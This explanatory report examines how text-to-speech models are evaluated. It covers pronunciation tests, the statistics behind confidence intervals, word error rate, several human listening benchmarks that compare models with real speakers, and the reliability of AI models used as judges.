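Text normalisation is the conversion of written forms into spoken words. Async's *How Accurately Do Commercial Streaming Text-To-Speech Models Pronounce Non-Standard Text?* gives the example of "$4.99", which should become "four dollars ninety-nine". Async points out that a developer who doesn't need speech immediately can have a language model rewrite the text first, but a live voice agent must respond too quickly for that.

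Artificial Analysis sends the sentences as written and leaves any normalisation setting at its default, so the score applies best to developers who plan to do the same. An audiobook publisher who spells out numbers beforehand, or a developer who turns on a good normaliser that is off by default, should get fewer errors than the score suggests.

Reviewers hear the clips in random order, without model names. They answer "yes", "no" or "I could not tell" when asked whether the model pronounced each marked passage naturally and correctly. More than 95% of each model's clips have at least three independent reviewers. Some clips have known answers, and Artificial Analysis excludes any reviewer who gets one wrong. The reviewers come from the same kind of screened panel as the English arena voters.

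The word "naturally" excludes readings that are complete but that no one would say, such as "six apostrophe two quotation mark" for a height of 6'2". It also leaves some room for taste, since one reviewer might accept an oddly stressed place name that another rejects.

### Scores and error bars

The score leaves out "could not tell" answers, so a model that receives 270 yes, 20 no and 10 "could not tell" answers scores 270/290, or 93.1%. If the uncertain answers counted as failures, the score would be 270/300, or 90.0%. Leaving them out is fair when a reviewer doesn't know how to pronounce a brand name, but less fair when the speech was too slurred to make out, because a real fault then doesn't lower the score.

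If those 300 answers came from 100 passages with three reviewers each, answers about the same passage would probably not be independent. When a model garbles an email address, for example, all three reviewers will probably answer no, even though the model made only one mistake. Treating the 290 usable answers as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.9 points. If reviewers always agreed, the test would have only about 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 5 points.

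A standard approximation covers the cases in between:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

In this formula, p is the score as a fraction, n is the number of answers, m is the number of reviewers per passage, and r is the correlation between reviewers' answers about the same passage, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With three reviewers and an r of 0.5, the margin is about 4.1 points. Artificial Analysis uses clustered standard errors, which group the answers by passage and account for the agreement found in the data. If reviewers mostly agree, adding more of them would narrow the margin only slightly, while adding passages would narrow it much more.

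As on the provider board, overlapping error bars don't always mean a tie, here because every model reads the same passages. For example, one model might misread 5 of 100 passages, and another might misread the same 5 and 7 more. Their scores would be 95% and 88%, with overlapping error bars, but the first model would have done better on all seven passages where the results differ. If the models were equally good, one of them would do better on all seven in only about 1 in 64 such tests.

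### What first place shows

Flash TTS's first-place rank doesn't show whether its lead was larger than the error bars. Readers would need its score, the runner-up's score and the interval for each. The rank also doesn't show how much Flash TTS improved on Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS or how far it led Flash-Lite TTS, and either of those models may be missing from the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis charts overall and category scores on its comparison page, where readers can compare them.

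The scores of later competitors give some idea of the range. *Fish Audio S3 Pro* (Cao, 2026) reported on 2 December that S3 Pro ranked first with 95.8%, ahead of Eleven v4 (91.7%), Fish Audio's older S2.1 Pro (88.1%) and Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 (74.4%). Cao is Fish Audio's chief executive, and a company may compare its product with well-known competitors instead of the closest ones, so Eleven v4 was not necessarily second.

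If Flash TTS is still on the leaderboard and the test hasn't changed, its score is at most 95.8%, which is S3 Pro's score. If S2.1 Pro was already listed when Flash TTS entered, Flash TTS scored at least 88.1%. A score of 88.1% would mean reviewers rejected its readings nearly three times as often as S3 Pro's.

S3 Pro leads Eleven v4 by 4.1 points. A test would need about 270 marked passages to distinguish that gap from chance, assuming reviewers always agreed and ignoring the advantage of testing both models on the same sentences. The methodology doesn't give the number of passages, and Cao gives the scores without error bars. The 21.4-point lead over Sonic 3.6 is much less likely to be due to chance, since about 20 passages would be enough to detect it.

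Small differences in score can matter on a telephone call. If a call contains ten passages as hard as those in the test, and the model's errors are independent, S3 Pro would read all ten correctly 65% of the time, compared with 42% for Eleven v4 and 5% for Sonic 3.6. Most calls are probably easier, but a call to confirm an address, a booking code and a payment could be nearly as hard.

Cao also gives category scores for Fish Audio's two models.

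| Category | S3 Pro | S2.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Words whose reading depends on context | 97.1% | 86.1% |
| Difficult names and terms | 92.9% | 87.3% |
| Exact sequences | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Overall | 95.8% | 88.1% |

Both models do worst on exact sequences, which include codes, file paths and email addresses. Reviewers rejected about one in eleven of even S3 Pro's readings of these. Cao claims first place for S3 Pro only overall and on shorthand, so other models, possibly including Flash TTS, may lead the remaining three categories.

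The overall score gives more weight to some categories than others. S3 Pro scored 95.8% overall, but the unweighted average of its four category scores is 94.6%. Both models' results imply that shorthand and context-dependent words account for roughly 70% of the answers. A model that is poor at email addresses can therefore still get a good overall score, and for a company that mostly reads out booking codes, the score for exact sequences is more relevant than the overall score.

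Pronunciation scores can also differ sharply from preference ranks. Cartesia announced in late August that Sonic 3.6 led both of Artificial Analysis's arenas, yet reviewers in the pronunciation test rejected about a quarter of its readings. VoiceArena found that clips with severe mispronunciations rarely won votes, so the most likely explanation is that most arena texts contain few passages as difficult as the test's, which gives a pleasant voice many chances to win. A model can still do well on both measures, as S3 Pro did when it led the pronunciation test while tied for first in listener preference.

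### Comparison with word error rate

The usual automatic alternative is word error rate, which compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the script. Gradium's *The most accurate multilingual text-to-speech, by the numbers* (2026) gives the standard formula:

word error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / words in the script

An insertion is an extra word in the transcript, a deletion is a missing word, and a substitution is one word in place of another. A lower rate is better. The method is cheap and fast enough to use on every new version of a model, whereas the human test needs at least three people to listen to nearly every clip.

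A correct reading can count as several errors. For example, a voice may read the five-word script "Your booking code is A1B2" perfectly, but the recogniser may transcribe it as "your booking code is A 1 B 2". Software that treats each separate character as a word then counts one substitution and three insertions, for an error rate of 4/5, or 80%.

Developers reduce this problem by normalising both texts before comparing them. They might make everything lower case, remove punctuation and write all numbers as digits. But no set of rules covers every case. Gradium gives the example of French verbs whose imperative and infinitive forms sound the same, so the recogniser can't choose the right spelling from the sound alone. Long serial numbers are also difficult, because people can reasonably group the digits in many ways.

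Recognisers also make mistakes. Gradium's staff checked the remaining errors in their test by hand and found that nearly all came from the recogniser, typing or grammar mistakes in the original script, or normalisation, rather than the speech. Gradium sells TTS and had the lowest average error rate in that test, at 1.11% across five languages, so it had little commercial reason to play down the result.

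In English, the six models in Gradium's test had error rates from 0.36% to 0.88%. If most of those errors came from the measurement, the ranking is very weak evidence of which model speaks English best. The test set is also easy, as Gradium acknowledges, with few long numbers, names or spelled-out codes. Cartesia's older Sonic-3 had an error rate of 0.83% on it. Sonic 3.6 scored 74.4% on Artificial Analysis's Pronunciation Robustness, but that test uses different texts and counts only the difficult parts, so the two results don't show that Cartesia's speech got worse.

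Error rates can also vary from day to day. Gradium describes a leaderboard of 27 models on which one error rate changed by 1.37 points within five days in September, while less than a point separated fifth place from fourteenth. A company could advertise its rank from a good day even if it lost that rank within the week.

Word error rate can also miss real mistakes. If a voice reads "the nurse cleaned the wound" but rhymes "wound" with "sound", a recogniser will probably still write "wound", because both pronunciations have the same spelling. The error rate is then zero, but a human reviewer would mark the pronunciation as wrong. A recogniser may also use the rest of the sentence to correctly guess a badly spoken name that a caller would have had to ask to hear again.

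The error-rate formula also counts all words equally. In a 20-word sentence about a prescription, one wrong word gives an error rate of 5%, whether that word is the dose or "the". Artificial Analysis would mark the dose and ask reviewers only about that.

Some automatic tests also use this idea. Cekura, which tests voice agents, uses several speech recognisers and checks only whether they transcribed the difficult parts correctly. According to Cao, S3 Pro scored 100% on Cekura's test and S2.1 Pro scored 97.3%, both higher than their scores from human reviewers. The two tests use different sentences, so the method may not explain the higher scores. Four models tied at 100% on Cekura's test, so it can no longer distinguish between the best ones.

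### Limits of the test

Pronunciation Robustness covers only English, while Flash TTS supports 130 languages. The rules for reading a date or a price differ between languages, so a model that reads "1 tsp" correctly in English may misread a Hindi abbreviation. Google's Voice Arena results cover seven languages, but they measure preference instead of correctness.

The test also uses only one voice per model. A model that reads a code correctly in its standard American voice might still slur it in a cloned voice or a strong regional accent. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of TTS, warns that biased training data can lead to uneven quality across demographic groups. A test with one US voice can't detect this unevenness, which is a particular concern for Flash TTS because Google promotes its ability to create voices with many accents.

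Each sentence stands alone, so the test doesn't measure whether a model pronounces a character's name the same way throughout a book. Reviewers don't score expression either.

The fixed set of sentences makes scores from different months easier to compare. But Artificial Analysis has to send the sentences to each company's servers to get the audio, so a company could in principle save them and train its next model on them. There is no evidence that Google or any other company has done this. This risk is lower for the arenas because Artificial Analysis refreshes their texts over time. Testing models on a second, unused set of sentences would show whether a model that scores above 95% reads new codes and names just as well.

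## Other listening tests and automatic judges

The listening tests behind the launch claims rank models only against each other, so a first place doesn't show how close the speech comes to a real person's. Three other tests include human recordings, and their results differ widely. In July, listeners in VOICE-H preferred Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to the real speakers. A month later, ratings on the Audio Realism Benchmark implied that listeners would choose a person over the same model more than 90% of the time.

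### VOICE-H

VOICE-H, which Askable Labs (2026) launched in July, tests TTS models on 100 English passages from Askable's collection of more than 40,000 recorded user interviews. The researchers chose passages of ten seconds to three minutes in which someone spoke with feeling, for example about something frustrating or exciting. Each model reads the transcripts, and the original recordings are included in the comparisons. Listeners rate two clips for naturalness, accuracy, and emotion and tone, then choose between them on a five-step scale and explain their choice.

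The first round included nine models, 300 participants in four countries and nearly 4,500 comparisons. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* that Gemini 3.1 came first with 1,101 points, ahead of the human recordings with 1,045 and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 with 1,041. Under the usual Elo formula, listeners would prefer Gemini 3.1 to the real speaker about 58% of the time, but this is only a rough guide because Askable's ratings also account for how strongly listeners preferred a clip. Gemini's lead over the human recordings was widest on emotion and tone, at 1,146 to 1,034.

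In September, Askable Labs added five models to its test, and Sonic 3.6 narrowly took first place from Gemini 3.1. It added Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS in October, which came second of 17 models in English with 1,107.1 points, behind Eleven v4 (1,109.1) and ahead of Sonic 3.6 (1,105.5) and Gemini 3.1 (1,089.0). Flash-Lite TTS was not in the test.

Askable declines to name a winner among those four. Each pair of systems was compared only about 100 times, once per passage. Each listener also cast up to 20 votes on a single passage, so the votes are not independent. To account for this, the researchers recalculated the ratings many times, randomly selecting listeners with all their votes rather than individual votes. By these estimates, Eleven v4 could be anywhere from 24 points behind Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS to 32 points ahead.

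The new model's 18-point lead over Gemini 3.1 is also within the margin of error. A lead that size would mean listeners prefer the new model about 53% of the time. This fits Voice Arena's English results, where the gap was 10 points.

VOICE-H also covers Spanish and French, with 50 passages and 14 models in each. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS came second in Spanish and fourth in French, which Google's Voice Arena table doesn't include. A model's rank can differ between languages. Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash was fifth in English but twelfth in French, where listeners complained far more about its voice and pronunciation. The leaderboard on Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* page can also combine the votes from all three languages, but 58% of them are from the English test.

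The comments show differences between Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Eleven v4 that their nearly equal English ratings hide.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | Eleven v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the character of the voice, per 100 appearances | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Negative comments about hesitations | 40 in 1,631 appearances | 14 in 1,630 appearances |
| Losses in which the listener called it too dramatic | 13 of 466 | 34 of 420 |
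| Losses in which the listener called it flat | 13 of 466 | 6 of 420 |
| Cost per English passage | $0.011 | $0.052 |

These two models drew the fewest complaints about voice character of any in the test. Speechmatics' model drew the most, at 24.8 per 100 appearances. The Google models' clearest weakness is timing. Chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 40 to 14. One French listener complained that the model stopped too long at commas. The counts of "dramatic" and "flat" are rougher because they come from a keyword search.

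At Askable's average of 645 characters per passage, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS costs about $17 per million characters at Google's promotional rate. That rate ends on 31 December 2026, when the price doubles to about $34, close to Gemini 3.1's standard price.

### How models outscored real people

Gemini 3.1 was the only model to beat the human recordings in July. By October, eight of the 17 models scored higher overall than the recordings. At least five of those eight were new since the first round, so newer models account for most of the change.

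The real speakers lost some votes because of poor sound quality. Their interviews had muffled audio, crackle, echo and sometimes traffic or a crying baby. Askable Labs counted 458 complaints about recording quality. Of these, 180 concerned the human clips, which lost 138 of those 180 comparisons. If they had lost only half, their share of all votes would have risen by about 3 percentage points, equivalent to roughly 20 Elo points. Gemini 3.1 led the real speakers by 56 Elo points in July, so poor sound probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although some listeners may have disliked the sound without mentioning it.

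Listeners also disliked some of the ways real people talk. They praised the speakers' "ums" and pauses 101 times and criticised them 98 times, compared with 55 and 19 for Sonic 3.6. The interviewees were talking to an AI moderator, often about past events, and many described emotional experiences in a matter-of-fact tone. Some listeners thought the real person was reading from a script. When listeners criticised a speaker's emotional delivery, the human clip lost 69 of 87 comparisons.

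The human clips had the third-lowest accuracy rating of the 18 systems. This is surprising because Askable took the text from the recordings and checked the transcripts by hand, so the words should match almost perfectly. Listeners were probably marking down unclear speech and unfamiliar accents instead of wrong words.

All four leading models scored higher than the real people on naturalness. A synthetic voice can't sound more human than a real person, so listeners must have taken "natural" partly to mean smooth, clear and well recorded. An audiobook publisher may want those qualities, but a high preference or naturalness score is weak evidence that a voice could pass for a person.

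### Asking which voice sounds human

In Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, vetted native speakers hear two clips of the same text, without model names, and pick the one that "sounds more human". The 500 texts are in American English, and most take about 15 seconds or less to read. They include phone agents' lines, conversations and explanations, with the hesitations and false starts of the original speech left in. Design Arena keeps the texts private and changes the names and topics in them, so that a model can't benefit from having seen the originals. A native speaker also records each text, and listeners compare these recordings with the models' clips.

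Baker's *Introducing Bland Speech v3*, published in August, charts the results for 13 models and the human recordings. The human recordings scored highest with 1,500 points, followed by Bland Speech v3, which Baker's company was launching, with 1,365. Gemini 3.1 was eighth of the 13 models with 1,037. In late October, it was 21st of 32 on the benchmark.

Baker's Elo scores imply that listeners would pick the person over Bland Speech v3 69% of the time and over Gemini 3.1 about 94% of the time. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS scored 1,109 points, 72 more than Gemini 3.1, so its newer models don't necessarily sound more human. The chart predates the 3.8 models.

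Gemini 3.1's very different results on VOICE-H and Audio Realism have several likely causes. VOICE-H measures preference, and a listener can prefer a polished voice while recognising that it is artificial. Its human recordings are also noisier. The texts suit different strengths, too. VOICE-H uses emotional stories averaging about 45 seconds, which is long enough for a model's expressiveness to show. Design Arena uses short, everyday speech and leaves out acting-heavy material such as game characters and dramatised fiction. In Hume AI's July tests, the two dimensions Gemini 3.1 led were acting and expressiveness.

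Baker argues that most speech models sound too polished in conversation because they learn from studio performances such as audiobooks. This argument also helps sell Bland's model, which the company trained on recorded conversations, but Bland's other results fit it. Artificial Analysis' *Bland Speech v3 Qualitäts-Elo-, Geschwindigkeits- und Preisanalyse* gives Bland Speech v3 a rating of 1,044 in the Provider Voice Arena, where Gemini 3.1 had 1,212 in August. Bland's model is thus well behind Google's when listeners judge which they prefer, although it is 328 points ahead when they judge which sounds more human.

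The choice of voice may also matter. Design Arena tests each model with one male and one female voice, choosing the ones the maker's documentation describes as most conversational. If the documentation describes the voices poorly, Design Arena could choose a less suitable one. VOICE-H shows how much a single voice can affect the votes. Of the 179 comparisons in which listeners used words such as "breathy" or "sultry", 80 involved Sonic 3.5. A different voice from the same model might have avoided many of those comments.

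### Cloned voices against their owners

Listeners in Vapi's *The Humanness Index* also choose which clip sounds more human, but every model speaks in a cloned voice, so the index accepts only models that can clone one. Vapi had four actors record 20 customer-support lines in a quiet room, with scripted false starts and filler words. Each model then clones the actors' voices and reads the same lines, so a listener may have to choose between an actor's recording and a clone of that actor's voice.

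None of the ten highest-rated models on Vapi's index in November came from Google, so Google can't claim a high place there for the 3.8 models. The ranking isn't evidence that Google's models did badly, since Vapi may not have tested them.

Vapi fixes the score for human recordings at 100, but a model that scores 77 is not necessarily 77% as convincing as a person. ElevenLabs' Turbo v2 has that score, and its underlying rating is 73 points below the human one. By the Elo formula, listeners would pick it over the actor about 40% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

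The table compares how a person would do against the highest-rated model in each test, according to the Elo formula.

| Test | Question | Human recordings | Votes for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOICE-H, July | Which clip do you prefer? | Interviews | 42% |
| Audio Realism, August | Which sounds more human? | Native speakers reading the lines | 69% |
| Humanness Index, November | Which sounds more human? | Actors reading the lines | 51% |

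Listeners answer the same question for the Humanness Index and Audio Realism, but the results differ widely. ElevenLabs v3 is the top model on the Humanness Index, 6 points behind the human recordings. On Audio Realism it was 562 points behind them, which means listeners would pick the human recording 96% of the time.

Audio quality may explain part of the difference. Vapi's example clip is at phone quality, which removes some of the detail that could reveal a voice as synthetic. A model may also do better when it clones a natural voice than when it uses one of its maker's own voices. Design Arena's vetted listeners may notice smaller faults than the website visitors Vapi invites to vote. A company that wants a convincing phone agent might give more weight to Vapi's result, because the company's callers will also hear the voice at phone quality.

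Listeners have also become worse at recognising real speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. They correctly identified real recordings 64.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% in a 2021 study, while accuracy on fake recordings stayed about the same. Because people are now more suspicious of real voices, a model could move closer to the human score without sounding any better.

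### Software as the judge

Human listening tests are slow and expensive. Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *EmergentTTS-Eval*, used an AI model that can process audio as the judge instead. Their benchmark has 1,645 texts in six categories:

- emotional dialogue
- interjections, stuttering and other vocal effects
- foreign phrases
- complicated sentence structure
- questions
- difficult pronunciation, such as web addresses and formulas

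To write the texts, the researchers started with human examples, had a language model add more, and then had it make each text harder in three rounds. Each speech system produces about seven hours of audio when it reads them all.

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the text, its category, detailed guidelines and two recordings in random order. One recording comes from the system under test and the other from a fixed opponent, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts. The judge writes out its reasoning, scores each recording from 0 to 3, and picks a winner or a tie. The final score is the system's win rate, with ties counted as half wins.

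The results ranged from 8.9% to 65.2%, where 50% would match OpenAI's model. The researchers tested no Google speech model, but they found that the voice matters a great deal. With the same kind of instructions, OpenAI's gpt-4o-audio-preview scored 61.6% on emotional dialogue with a voice called Alloy and 88.8% with one called Ballad.

An automatic judge is most useful for cheap, repeated experiments whose answers can be checked. Manku and colleagues tested whether a language model could make difficult texts easier to pronounce by rewriting them first, for example by spelling out symbols. The rewriting raised the win rate on difficult pronunciation from 51.7% to 76.7%. A standard rule-based tool lowered the rate slightly, to 50.1%, partly because it turned some numbers into nonsense. Evaluating one speech system on the full benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $50.

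To check the judge, the researchers had eight people compare 512 pairs of clips, covering eight systems against the same OpenAI opponent. The people's ranking and Gemini's had a Spearman correlation of 0.905. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Gemini ranked the eight systems in broadly the right order, but not every system was in the right place. A correlation of 0.905 means that the squared rank differences add up to 8, which could result from four pairs of neighbouring systems being swapped.

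The systems varied so much in quality that getting their broad order right was fairly easy. Another judge, Qwen 2.5 Omni, gave nearly every system a win rate close to 50%, which the researchers describe as almost random, yet its ranking still correlated at 0.881 with the human ranking. A high correlation in this test is therefore weak evidence that a judge could separate Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS from Eleven v4, which are 2 points apart on VOICE-H. The human judges also used criteria adapted from the AI judge's instructions, which probably brought the two rankings closer together.

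*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* compares seven AI judges with human ratings from Hume AI's July speech tests. The judges matched the human ratings best on questions with a checkable answer. Agreement was weak on acoustic quality, on how well a voice suited an acting role, and especially on whether a voice still sounded like the same speaker when the delivery became, for example, very slow or furious.

The AI judges' ratings of expression had an average correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. This fell to 0.25 when the researchers removed the tests in which the text or instructions made the intended emotion obvious. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a judge with a correlation of 0.47 would agree with people around 66% of the time about which of two performances is better. At 0.25, it would agree around 58% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. The AI judges also did worse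 on clips that people disagreed about.

Hume sells human evaluations, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the limits of automatic ones. The result still matters for speech benchmarks because expression strongly influences listeners' preferences. On VOICE-H, emotion and tone accounted for 46% of the weight in predicting overall preference, and naturalness for 35%. Accuracy, the quality on which AI judges are most dependable, accounted for 19%.

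It is also unclear whether a Gemini judge would favour Gemini voices. Four of the seven judges in Hume's comparison were Google models, and other developers use Gemini as a judge, as StepFun did for voice design. Manku and colleagues found that three Google judges and two OpenAI judges ranked the systems in almost the same order, even though several of the systems were OpenAI's. This is some evidence that OpenAI's judges don't favour OpenAI's voices, but the test included no Google voices, so it doesn't show whether Google's judges favour Google's.
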